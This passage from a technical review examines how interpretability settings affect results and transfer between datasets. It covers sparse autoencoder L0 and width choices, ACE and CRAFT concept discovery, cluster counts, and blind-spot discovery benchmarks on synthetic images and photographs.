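The theorem explains why the SAE in the five-feature experiment moved away from the correct solution, but it doesn't fully explain the pattern of mixing. Strengths are positive, so the formula always favours adding some of feature j, even if the two features are independent and only sometimes coincide. In the experiments, however, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a minus sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the formula changes sign for negatively correlated features, but a product of two positive strengths cannot be negative. A likelier reason for the mismatch is that the theorem assumes an SAE without offsets, while the trained SAEs had them. The proof therefore supports the claim that a low L0 makes correct latents unstable, but the evidence for which features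 mix, and with which sign, is experimental.

### Plots of sparsity against reconstruction

Researchers who propose a new SAE design usually train it and its competitors at several values of L0, plot reconstruction error against L0, and prefer the design with the lowest curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made this plot for the 50-feature model and added a curve for an SAE built from the true features. Below the true L0 of 11, this correct SAE had higher error than the trained ones. Anyone choosing by the plot would have rejected it in favour of SAEs whose latents, at the lowest values of L0, bore little relation to any true feature.

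The objection applies only below the true L0, since above it the correct SAE has enough active latents to include every feature in a typical input. But nobody knows the true L0 for a real model, so a reader cannot tell which part of the plot to trust.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that ranking designs by reconstruction also gives the wrong order in a much larger synthetic model, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. These features overlap, correlate and form hierarchies like that of "golden retriever" under "dog". Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their active latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct each activation from smaller parts of their dictionary, matched the features best despite poor reconstruction.

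### Changing L0 during training, and setting it indirectly

If the right L0 is unknown, starting too high is safer than starting too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature model with an L0 that moved steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps and stayed there for another 5,000. An SAE that started at 20 ended with the correct latents. One that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end, probably because it had learned mixtures early on and got stuck in a local minimum. The researchers ran this test only on synthetic data.

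The web post proposes training one SAE on the sum of two reconstruction errors, one at a low L0 and one at a high L0, so that no single L0 has to be correct. With the right balance between the two errors, the SAE recovered all 20 features. This replaces one setting with three (the two L0 values and their relative weight), although the three together may be easier to get roughly right.

JumpReLU SAEs gave the most useful result for transfer. Each latent has its own threshold, learned during training, and outputs zero below it. The researcher sets λ_s, the weight of the sparsity penalty, rather than choosing L0 directly. On the 50-feature model, Anthropic's training procedure produced an L0 close to the true 11 for a wide range of λ_s values, so getting roughly the right sparsity did not require precise tuning.

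Sensitivity therefore depends on which quantity the researcher sets. Varying L0 in a BatchTopK SAE will change the latents a great deal, while varying λ_s in a JumpReLU SAE may hardly change them, even on the same data. A claim that SAEs are sensitive or robust to sparsity is incomplete without the setting and the range of values.

This could also matter when a setting moves to new data. Suppose the benchmark has a true L0 of 11 and the target has a true L0 of 30. A copied L0 of 11 would be far too low on the target, but a copied λ_s might allow the SAE to reach a value near 30. The JumpReLU experiment did not test this, because it used only one synthetic model. A direct test would apply the same λ_s to several synthetic models with different true L0s. *SynthSAEBench* instead used a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until a JumpReLU SAE reaches a chosen L0. This makes designs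 easy to compare at equal sparsity, but it overrides any tendency for the SAE to settle near the true L0.

### Results in language models

For real language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used sparse probing on labelled concepts as a stand-in for the match with true features. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on activations from two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens from a large, mixed text collection, with three seeds per value of L0. They ran more than 100 probing tasks with a classifier limited to 16 latents and measured the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of true cases detected).

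The F1 score peaked at an L0 of around 200 in both models. Below that value, the directions of the latents overlapped much more, as in the synthetic models.

In a further experiment on Gemma's layer 12, the researchers compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU. Both did badly when L0 was very low, but JumpReLU lost much less than BatchTopK when L0 was high. F1 differed by less than 0.1 across a sweep from an L0 of 10 to more than 2,000, so SAEs are not very sensitive to L0 by this measure. But F1 may understate the damage to individual latents, because a classifier that uses 16 latents can recover one concept by combining several latents that each mix concepts.

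Two models from different companies peak at about the same L0, which is mildly encouraging for transfer. But all these SAEs had the same width and were trained on the same collection of text, so the experiment does not show what happens when the text changes. The number of concepts in a typical token may well differ between legal contracts and casual chat. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the correct L0 as a property of a given training distribution.

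After training, a BatchTopK SAE switches to a fixed threshold, so when a user downloads one and runs it on new text, the number of active latents can differ from the L0 in its documentation. The user can measure the new number without labels, but has no true L0 to compare it with.

The researchers also looked up the L0 of SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and in SAELens, a software library for training SAEs. Most were below 100, whereas they estimated the right L0 for Gemma's layer 12 at 200 to 250. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because the listed SAEs cover many models, layers and widths, and they estimated the right L0 for only a few layers of two small models. Width matters because an SAE with fewer latents can represent fewer features and so needs a lower L0. In the 50-feature model,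 the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6 when the SAE had only 25 latents. The finding is still a good reason to check a public default before copying it.

### Is there one correct L0?

The synthetic experiments assume that features are fixed directions, and most also assume that these directions are perpendicular. Many researchers think language models hold more features than they have dimensions, in which case the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the 50-feature experiment in 40 dimensions, and the latents still overlapped least at roughly the true L0. They did not test concepts that are not directions, such as days of the week arranged in a circle.

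The larger model in *SynthSAEBench* has a true L0 of 34. The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each, and describe 25 as a good setting for most designs. A best value below 34 fits their argument, since these SAEs are too narrow to represent all 16,384 features. But none of these L0 values gave correct latents. The best SAEs detected the true features with an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained with labels. A higher L0 also raised recall and lowered precision, so the best value depends partly on which kind of error the user wants to avoid.

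Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, independently tested whether the right L0 is enough for an SAE to recover the true features. They placed 3,200 statistically independent features in 100 dimensions, which is far more crowded than the 50-feature model, and set the width and L0 of their SAEs to the true values, 3,200 and 20. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, and for BatchTopK only three of the 3,200 features had a closely matching latent. With a more realistic mixture of common and rare features, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, although all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations.

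Korznikov and colleagues did not vary L0 in this experiment, so their results do not contradict the claim that a wrong L0 causes mixing. They do show that the right L0 can be far from sufficient. They also cast doubt on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's assumption in *Sparse but Wrong* that their BatchTopK results would apply to TopK because the designs are so similar. TopK differs only in choosing the strongest latents separately for each input, but in the crowded model it succeeded almost completely where BatchTopK almost completely failed.

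A peak in sparse probing scores near an L0 of 200 is only indirect evidence that the latents there are correct. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random, fixed latent directions scored nearly as well on sparse probing as fully trained ones at every L0 they tried, from 80 to 320. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, also reports problems with several standard SAE metrics.

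There may also be no single L0 that suits every latent. On Gemma's layer 12, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly training activations point along each latent's direction. Latents that mix few features should give values close to zero on most inputs. At an L0 of 750, more values were close to zero than at 200, but there was also a separate group of very large values. The researchers suspect that some latents had become purer while others had become more mixed, and take this as a sign that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. If that is right, the L0 of a BatchTopK SAE is always a compromise. JumpReLU SAEs cope better with a high L0, possibly because each latent has its own threshold.

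The right number of active latents may also vary between inputs. *SoftSAE* (2026) proposes an SAE that learns how many latents to use for each input, and reports that it uses more for complex texts and images than for simple ones. The method requires more computation, and it still needs tuning because its transition from soft to hard selection of latents must be handled carefully.

The clearest evidence for a low L0 comes from Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They tested whether a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of that text. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, a small older language model, at three widths and three values of k, the maximum number of active latents per token. As k rose from 32 to 64 to 128, the probability that a rare latent stayed active fell from 0.645 to 0.591 to 0.497. Width made almost no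 difference. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so choosing k by reconstruction error would have selected the value with the least stable rare latents.

Huang and colleagues trace the loss to the cut-off between the latents that TopK keeps and those it discards. The last latent kept and the first one discarded had almost equal scores in 10% of cases at k = 32 and in 54% at k = 128. When the scores are that close, a small change in wording can change which of the two is kept.

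This conflicts with the advice to use an L0 near 200 only if stable latents are also correct, which the same experiments give reason to doubt. In the widest SAEs, with k at 128, rare latents stayed active with probability 0.793 after 200,000 training tokens but only 0.585 after 10 million. If stability measured correctness, fifty times as much training would have made the latents less correct. A latent that mixes several features may be more stable because more words in a paraphrase can activate it. Nobody has estimated the true L0 for this layer of GPT-2, so 128 may also be too high there.

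Latents are also easier to describe at a lower L0. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained two SAE designs at values of k from 10 to 160 and measured how well a written description of a latent predicts where it will be active. The success rate fell for both designs as k grew. A user who wants latents that are easy to describe would therefore choose a lower L0 than one who follows the probing results from Gemma and Llama.

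## The number of concepts a method is asked to find

L0 limits how many concepts can be active in one input. Users also have to decide how many concepts a method may find in total. This number is the width for an SAE, the number of clusters k for k-means, and the rank (the number of columns in V) for a matrix factorisation. Papers often give an SAE's width as an expansion factor, which is the width divided by the activation dimension.

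Raising the number of concepts has a different effect in each method. In k-means, a larger k cuts the same data into smaller groups. In a factorisation, an extra concept can supply a missing part of an input or duplicate an existing concept. An SAE can use only a few concepts at a time, so training encourages latents that represent whole combinations of concepts.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

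Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a narrow SAE corresponds to several more specific latents in a wider one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Bricken and colleagues (2023). A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters within base64. Neither SAE is wrong, and the choice between them depends on whether someone wants to know if the model recognises base64 or which kinds of base64 it distinguishes.

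Absorption is more harmful. Suppose a model has features for "animal" and "dog", and every mention of a dog contains both. An SAE with correct latents needs two active latents for each mention. If its "dog" latent instead points along "animal" plus "dog", the "animal" latent can stay off. The reconstruction is just as good with fewer active latents, so a sparsity penalty favours this solution. The "animal" latent then responds to cats and horses but not to dogs, and anyone who names it from its strongest examples will probably miss the exception. A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents like "dog", and therefore for more exceptions of this kind.

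An SAE with too few latents has a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) demonstrates with an SAE that has only one latent. Take the same two features, each with strength 1 when present, and suppose that 30% of inputs mention an animal other than a dog, 10% mention a dog, and the rest mention neither. If the latent points at an angle θ away from "animal" and towards "dog", the average squared error is

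$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The first term is the error on other animals, which is zero when the latent is exactly "animal". The second is the error on dogs, which is zero at 45 degrees, where the latent is an equal mixture of both features. The total is lowest where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.1}{0.3},$$

or at about 17 degrees. The error there is 0.070, compared with 0.100 for a latent that represents only "animal". *Feature Hedging* finds the same pattern whether the general feature occurs more often alone or together with the specific one: the loss has a single minimum, and it always lies between the general feature and the sum of the two.

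As with an L0 that is too low, mixing features lowers the squared error, but here the cause is that the dictionary has too few latents. In the paper's experiment with features that tend not to occur together, a stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the unwanted negative component did not make any more latents active. But widening the SAE to one latent per feature recovered the true features despite their correlation.

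Narrow dictionaries encourage hedging, while wide ones encourage splitting and absorption. Nobody knows the true width for a language model, and in Korznikov and colleagues' crowded synthetic model, even using the true width was not enough for most SAE designs.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues used a technique they call stitching to test whether a wide SAE contains the latents of a narrow one plus some extras. If it did, the choice of width would matter less, because a user could train the widest SAE practical and ignore the latents they did not need. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths from 768 (the number of dimensions in the activations) to 98,304, and two SAEs for the larger model Gemma 2 2B.

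Stitching takes a latent from a wider SAE, adds it to a narrower one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked, and the researchers call it novel. If the error rises, the combined SAE is representing the same information twice, so they call the latent a reconstruction latent and swap it in for its counterparts in the narrower SAE. Testing every combination would take too long, so they instead classed a latent as novel if its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the narrower SAE was below a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma.

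Adding novel latents and then swapping the others increased the SAE's width step by step from 768 to 12,288, and the error fell on average at each step. The novel latents show that the narrow SAEs had missed some information altogether. But some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the narrower SAE at once, which splitting cannot explain. They seemed to combine general concepts into more complex ones.

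The paper illustrates this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and uses two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and uses only one. A sparsity penalty favours the nine, although they contain no new information. The larger SAE has no latent for "blue", so a user looking for everything blue has to find and combine three latents.

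To look for such combinations in real SAEs, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the latent directions of the first. The meta-SAE broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts resembled latents from smaller SAEs. The researchers conclude that the choice of width is subjective and advise users to try several widths on their own task.

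This is good evidence that wide dictionaries do more than extend narrow ones, but weaker evidence about individual latents. The test for novelty relies on reconstruction error, which incorrect latents can also reduce. The similarity threshold is also a setting, and the researchers needed very different values for the two models. They trained only one SAE at each of the eight widths, which double from 768 to 98,304, so some of the differences between neighbouring widths may be due to the seed. The meta-SAE has its own width and sparsity, and other values might have divided "Einstein" differently.

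The colour example shows why a width tuned on a benchmark may not transfer. If the scorer looks for one latent per label, the narrow SAE will score higher on a benchmark with labels for "blue" and "square", and the wide SAE will score higher on one with labels for "blue square" and "red circle". Tuning width on annotations therefore favours the level of detail the annotators used, which may not be the level the user of the target data wants.

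### Clustering image segments with ACE

ACE clusters the activations of image segments to find the concepts that an image classifier uses to recognise one class, such as police vans. Before computing the activations, it enlarges each segment to the classifier's input size and fills the space around it with grey. It then removes outliers and rare clusters, and scores each remaining cluster by TCAV, the share of the class's images for which moving the activation towards the concept raises the classifier's score for the class.

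In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) applied ACE to 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the Inception-V3 classifier. They fixed at least six settings.

| Setting | Value | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Images per class | 50 | With fewer images, a concept may not occur often enough to form a cluster |
| Segments per image | 15, 50 and 80 | Large segments show objects and their parts, small ones show colours and textures |
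| Layer | "mixed_8", a late layer | Earlier layers group segments by colour and texture, later ones by object |
| Number of clusters | 25 | Too few clusters merge concepts, too many divide them |
| Segments kept per cluster | 40 | Keeping more gives more varied examples but lets in more outliers |
| Frequency cut-offs | Several rules | Stricter rules remove concepts that occur in few images |

Each image yields 145 segments, so 50 images yield about 7,250. ACE keeps at most 40 segments from each of 25 clusters, or 1,000 in total, so at least 86% of the segments are left out of the final concepts. Raising the number of clusters while still keeping up to 40 segments from each would also raise the share of segments that ACE keeps, so the effect would not come from finer clusters alone.

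Ghorbani and colleagues tried other clustering algorithms too. One of them, affinity propagation, sets the number of clusters automatically and usually produced 30 to 70, which they then had to merge. They say that k-means with 25 clusters worked best, but give no scores for the alternatives. For segment size, they pooled all three sizes instead of choosing one. This makes the result less dependent on a single choice, although someone still has to choose the three sizes.

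They tested the resulting concepts on 30 people. Participants correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. When they described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. These results are good, but they cover only one configuration and don't show how the concepts would change with another.

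The paper's appendix describes two kinds of failure. In rare cases, ACE returned meaningless or incoherent concepts because of errors in segmentation, clustering or the similarity measure, but none of these was among the five most important concepts for any of the 100 classes. ACE also returned apparent duplicates, such as three separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, all with similarly high importance scores. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether they should form one concept.

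The ocean surfaces resemble feature splitting in SAEs, and lowering k might well merge them. But k applies to all clusters at once, so lowering it might also merge two concepts that should stay apart. The odd-one-out test would not detect the duplicates, because a set of wavy ocean surfaces is coherent by itself and looks redundant only beside the other two sets.

The researchers suggest, as future work, tuning ACE's settings separately for each class, because natural scenes may contain fewer concepts than city scenes. If so, no single value of k can suit every class in a data set, and there is little reason to expect a value chosen on one data set to suit another.

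### Factorising image crops with CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) replaced several of these steps. It starts from the images that the classifier assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, so that the concepts can also explain its mistakes. It takes random rectangular crops instead of segments, which avoids the grey filling. It then applies NMF to the crops' activations, so a crop that shows both a chainsaw and a pair of jeans can contain some of each concept, whereas k-means has to assign it to one cluster.

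The main settings are the crop size, the layer and the rank. Small crops may cut off large objects, while large ones often contain several concepts that always appear together, which the factorisation cannot separate. The rank was 25 in all of the paper's experiments, the same as k in ACE. But clustering puts each crop in one of 25 groups, while NMF can combine its 25 concepts in many ways, so a good value for one method is not necessarily good for the other.

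CRAFT reduces the dependence on the layer and the rank by working recursively. If a concept is hard to understand, the user selects the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer to get sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues tested this on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people. With sub-concepts instead of the original ones, accuracy on an odd-one-out task rose from 70% to 75% among the experts, a difference that could be due to chance, and from 61% to 67% among the others. When asked which group an image fitted better, participants chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. The more detailed concepts were somewhat more coherent, but they also came from an earlier layer, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of concepts.

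The rank can also change which concepts look important. CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, passes the altered activations through the rest of the network, and measures how much the output varies. A concept's importance, called its total Sobol index, is

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where Y is the output and M_{∼i} stands for the random multipliers of all concepts except i. The numerator is the variation that remains when only concept i can change.

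In an invented example, the output is a sum to which "ocean" contributes 2 at full strength and "boat" contributes 1.5, which gives them importance scores of 0.64 and 0.36. If a higher rank splits "ocean" into two duplicates that contribute 1 each, the duplicates score 0.24 each and "boat" scores 0.53. "Boat" becomes the most important concept although the network has not changed. This happens because the variance depends on the square of each contribution, so each duplicate has only a quarter of the original concept's variance.

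Fel and colleagues also compared CRAFT with ACE by how well their explanations helped people predict a classifier's decisions. On a scale where people without explanations score 1, CRAFT scored 1.53 and ACE 1.15 on a task with huskies and wolves. CRAFT scored 1.38 without its heatmaps, which ACE does not provide. On a harder task with two species of fox, both methods scored below 1. The comparison used one configuration of each method, so some of the gap may reflect how well those settings suited the images. NMF also has more than one solution for the same data, and although the researchers saw little variation between runs, they note that this is not guaranteed.

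### What published sweeps have found

Some papers vary the number of concepts and report the results. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ECO-Concept, a text classifier that learns concepts while it learns its task. The concepts compete for the words in a text, and the model classifies the text using only the total attention each concept receives. A language model then describes each concept and marks the words in new texts that fit the description. Further training rewards concepts whose attention matches those marks.

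The researchers tried 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 concepts. Most of their metrics were best at 20, and the number of concepts had little effect on classification accuracy. Above 20, fewer of the concepts had a clear meaning and more overlapped. Even at 20, the researchers claim only that over half of the concepts were meaningful.

Accuracy would therefore have been a poor guide to the number of concepts, because it can stay flat while the concepts change. With the coloured shapes, a classifier can identify blue squares equally well from separate latents for "blue" and "square" or from one latent for "blue square", but a person reading the explanations would see different concepts in each case.

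Sun and colleagues nevertheless chose the weights of three terms in their training loss by validation accuracy. The four best combinations they list differ very little in accuracy, ranging from 92.9% to 93.7% on film reviews, for example. They report only classification scores for these combinations, so readers cannot tell whether a lower-scoring one produced clearer concepts.

The sweep also affects the comparison with other methods. All the concept-based methods in the paper use 20 concepts, the best value for ECO-Concept. The competitors include an NMF method, which may do better with a different number. Giving every method the same number is fair only if the number affects them all in the same way.

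Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) tested SAE expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32 in *Med-SegLens*, a study of networks that outline tumours and anatomical structures in brain scans. At 8, the latents were broad and hard to interpret. At 32, features split into fragments and a much larger share of latents were dead, meaning they never became active. The researchers chose 16 as the best compromise and used it in all their experiments.

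Ahmed and colleagues say that a factor of 16 worked best across data sets, but they plot results only for scans of adults with brain tumours. They then used the same factor for scans of children, patients in sub-Saharan Africa and healthy adults, and later for CT scans of other organs and photographs of faces. They did not measure the regret of this transferred setting. They do note that SAE latents are sensitive to the training data and that other data sets may produce additional latents, which is a good reason to repeat the sweep.

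The choice could affect one of the paper's main results, the share of latents that match between SAEs trained on different groups of patients. This share was 58.9% between adults and children, compared with 43.2% between adults and the sub-Saharan group. A wider SAE might split the same feature differently in each group and so lower these percentages. The sweep measured reconstruction error, explained variance and dead latents, which don't show whether the percentages would hold at 8 or 32.

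A third sweep varies the number of clusters. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) runs k-means separately on several layers of an image classifier and explains each image by the sequence of clusters it passes through. The researchers measure faithfulness by training a second model to predict the classifier's output from these sequences alone. For a classifier of five hair colours, faithfulness was 78% with a single cluster in the final layer, which carries no information because it contains every image. Faithfulness rose to 81% with five clusters, 88% with ten and about 90% with fifteen, then levelled off.

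Their rule is to take the smallest number of clusters at which faithfulness levels off, because every extra cluster multiplies the number of possible sequences. The rule requires no concept labels, so a user can apply it again to new data instead of reusing the same number. But faithfulness has much the same weakness as reconstruction error, because more clusters usually give the second model more information, whether or not a person would recognise what they represent.

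Another experiment by Kroeger and Bindschaedler shows that using too few clusters can hide a distinct group of images. They trained a classifier on photographs in which most cats had a red patch and most dogs a blue one. Although there were only two classes, a sweep repeatedly found a third group in the final layer. It contained 416 cats and 431 dogs with patches of many colours, for which the classifier could not use patch colour as a shortcut. With only two clusters, k-means would have had to put these images with the red or the blue ones.

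### Varying several settings together

Most of these sweeps change one setting and hold the others fixed, which is safe only if the settings do not interact. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50-feature model, for example, the narrower SAE needed a lower L0. A researcher who compared both widths at the wide SAE's best L0 would have underestimated the narrow one.

Ahmed and colleagues compared layers on the children's scans and expansion factors on the adults' scans, and kept the average number of active latents (L0) at 32 throughout. Their results therefore cannot show whether an expansion factor of 16 would still be best at another layer or another L0.

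Kroeger and Bindschaedler varied CRAFT's rank and crop size together to find a fair configuration to compare with their own method. They ran each combination with two seeds and gave it four scores that needed no labels. One score measured how similar the concepts were between seeds, another how little the concepts overlapped, and the other two how far importance was concentrated in a few concepts. The researchers rescaled each score so that the worst combination got 0 and the best got 1, then chose the combination closest to 1 on all four. They broke ties in favour of fewer concepts.

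This procedure can detect interactions that separate sweeps miss, and it gave a competing method its own settings, which few papers do. But the chosen combination depends on which others are in the sweep. If the candidates' stability scores range only from 0.80 to 0.82, rescaling stretches that range to 0–1. Adding one very unstable candidate would shrink the same difference to almost nothing, and a different combination could then score highest. Two of the four scores also reward concentrating importance in a few concepts, which may favour low ranks.

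Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence of robustness from a joint sweep. They found that width, unlike k, hardly affected whether rare latents stayed active on a paraphrase, which supports reusing a width if stability under paraphrase is what matters. Leask and colleagues, who also studied layer 8 of GPT-2, found that the latents themselves change with width. The two findings are compatible because two dictionaries can be equally stable and still divide the same text into different concepts.

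## Finding a classifier's blind spots: from synthetic images to photographs

Researchers have tuned the settings of blind-spot discovery methods on synthetic images and then run the same methods on photographs, with known blind spots in both. These methods take a trained classifier and images with class labels, and return a ranked list of groups of images on which the classifier seems to fail.

### Four methods and their main settings

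Plumb and colleagues compared four methods. Each represents images as vectors and then groups the vectors, taking the classifier's errors into account.

Barlow uses a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the images, each time by the value of one entry in their vectors. Each final branch is a candidate group. The main setting is the tree's maximum depth, and a shallow tree can produce only a few broad groups.

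Spotlight searches for dense regions where the classifier's loss is high. Its main setting is the minimum weight of a group, which keeps the search from selecting only a few of the worst errors.

Domino clusters images by their vectors, true labels and predicted labels together. The vectors come from CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions from the web. The setting γ controls how much errors count relative to image similarity.

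PlaneSpot clusters the classifier's activations instead. Its main setting is w, the weight on the classifier's confidence. At w = 0, confidence has no effect on the clusters.

### SpotCheck

With real images, nobody can list every coherent group on which a classifier fails, so a group that a method returns may be a false alarm or a discovery if it matches no known blind spot. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, which generates synthetic tests, to remove this ambiguity.

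SpotCheck draws simple images of squares, rectangles, circles and text. In each data set, six to eight features vary, such as an object's presence, colour or texture, and each feature has two values. A classifier learns to detect whether an image contains a square. To create a blind spot, the researchers choose five to seven feature values, for example blue striped squares with orange text on a speckled background, and mislabel every training image that has all of them. They generated 100 configurations, each with its own data set, classifier and one to three blind spots. The classifiers were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

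Mislabelling every image in a group is a crude way to create a blind spot, and real blind spots probably rarely arise this way. But less extreme methods were unreliable. When the researchers mislabelled only half of the images in each group, 36 of 50 classifiers learned all the intended blind spots. When they left the images out of training, none of the classifiers did.

To score a method, they first calculate the precision of each returned group Gₖ with respect to each true blind spot Ψₘ, which is the share of the group's images that lie in the blind spot:

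$$P_{k,m} = \frac{|G_k \cap \Psi_m|}{|G_k|}.$$

A group belongs to a blind spot if its precision is at least λ_p. Let Uₘ be all the images in groups that belong to Ψₘ. The method has found the blind spot if Uₘ contains at least a share λ_r of its images. The discovery rate is the share of the M true blind spots that the method finds:

$$\mathrm{DR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left(\frac{|U_m \cap \Psi_m|}{|\Psi_m|} \geq \lambda_r\right).$$

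The false discovery rate is the share of the K returned groups that belong to no blind spot:

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left(\max_m P_{k,m} < \lambda_p\right).$$

The discovery rate depends heavily on the two thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blind spot has 100 images. A method returns one group of 50 images, 45 of them from the blind spot, and another group of 60, 40 of them from the rest of the blind spot. If both thresholds are 0.8, only the first group is precise enough, and it contains 45% of the blind spot, so the discovery rate is 0. If both thresholds are 0.5, both groups are precise enough, and together they contain 85% of the blind spot, so the discovery rate is 1.

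### How far the scores moved with the setting

Plumb and colleagues tuned each method's main setting on 20 separate configurations and left all other settings at their defaults. They used thresholds of 0.8 in the synthetic experiments.

| Method | Setting and values tried | Lowest and highest discovery rate | Value chosen | Discovery rate on the 100 new configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | Maximum depth, 3 to 12 | 0.07 to 0.48 | 11 | 0.43 |
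| Spotlight | Minimum weight, 0.005 to 0.04 | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Domino | γ, 5 to 20 | 0.48 to 0.72 | 10 | 0.64 |
| PlaneSpot | w, 0 to 0.1 | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.88 |

Sensitivity, as defined earlier, is 0.41 for Barlow, 0.40 for Spotlight, 0.24 for Domino and 0.38 for PlaneSpot. These figures depend heavily on which values the researchers tried. Leaving out w = 0 lowers PlaneSpot's sensitivity to 0.08, so a user has to give the classifier's confidence some weight, but the exact amount matters little. Spotlight has a narrower range of good values. It found 88% of the blind spots at a minimum weight of 0.01 or 0.02, but only about half at 0.005 or 0.04.

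A poor setting can also change which method looks best. PlaneSpot easily beat Domino when both were tuned, but at w = 0 it found fewer blind spots than a well-tuned Domino. If researchers tune only their own method, it could therefore rank first just because it was tuned.

The false discovery rate would have been a bad way to choose these settings. It was 0 for Barlow at a depth of 3, where Barlow found only 7% of the blind spots, and 0 for Spotlight at a minimum weight of 0.04, where Spotlight missed more than half.

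All four methods scored 0.05 to 0.09 lower on the 100 new configurations than on the 20 used for tuning. Some loss is normal, because choosing the best of several values on a small sample favours values that did well there by chance. The 20 configurations may also have been slightly easier. The methods still ranked in the same order, so settings transferred well between data sets from the same generator.

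### Two settings with the same average

Spotlight's average discovery rate was 0.88 at both 0.01 and 0.02, and its average false discovery rates were close, at 0.06 and 0.08. These averages give little reason to prefer either value, but the two settings performed very differently when Plumb and colleagues separated the blind spots defined by five, six and seven features.

The size of the blind spots is a likely reason. Each extra feature roughly halves the number of matching images, so a blind spot defined by seven features has about a quarter as many images as one defined by five. A minimum weight that suits the larger blind spot may be too high for the smaller one.

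The choice between 0.01 and 0.02 depends on whether broad or narrow failures matter more to the user, and averaging over a benchmark's mixture of blind spots hides this. If the target data has a different mixture, the two settings may no longer perform equally well. Plumb and colleagues conclude that even one classifier may have no single best setting, because its blind spots can vary in size. A user could run Spotlight at both values and inspect both lists, but would have more groups to review.

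### From drawings to photographs

Plumb and colleagues ran the test on photographs using COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. The classifiers had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. They again induced blind spots with wrong labels, either for one kind of object, such as zebras, or for a combination, such as elephants with people. Photographs are harder to control, and only 65 of 90 classifiers learned all their intended blind spots. The researchers analysed only those 65 and lowered both thresholds to 0.5.

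The researchers also ran a smaller test with classifiers that had to tell birds from other animals in OpenImages, another collection of photographs. Each blind spot was one kind of bird, such as chickens. The precision threshold was 0.5 and the recall threshold only 0.3.

| Method | Discovery rate on synthetic images | On COCO | On OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
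| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Every method found far fewer blind spots on COCO than on synthetic images, even though the looser thresholds made success easier. A discovery rate from SpotCheck is therefore a poor predictor of how many blind spots a user will find in photographs. PlaneSpot still ranked first and Barlow last, but Spotlight fell from well above Domino to well below it. On OpenImages, Spotlight and Domino were practically tied.

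The general trends transferred better. On both synthetic images and COCO, the methods found a smaller share of the blind spots when a classifier had more of them, and they had more trouble with specific blind spots than with broad ones. The exception was Spotlight, which followed the specificity trend on COCO but not on synthetic images. This exception may depend on the minimum weight chosen, since changing it altered Spotlight's results for different specificities.

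### How much of the drop is due to the settings?

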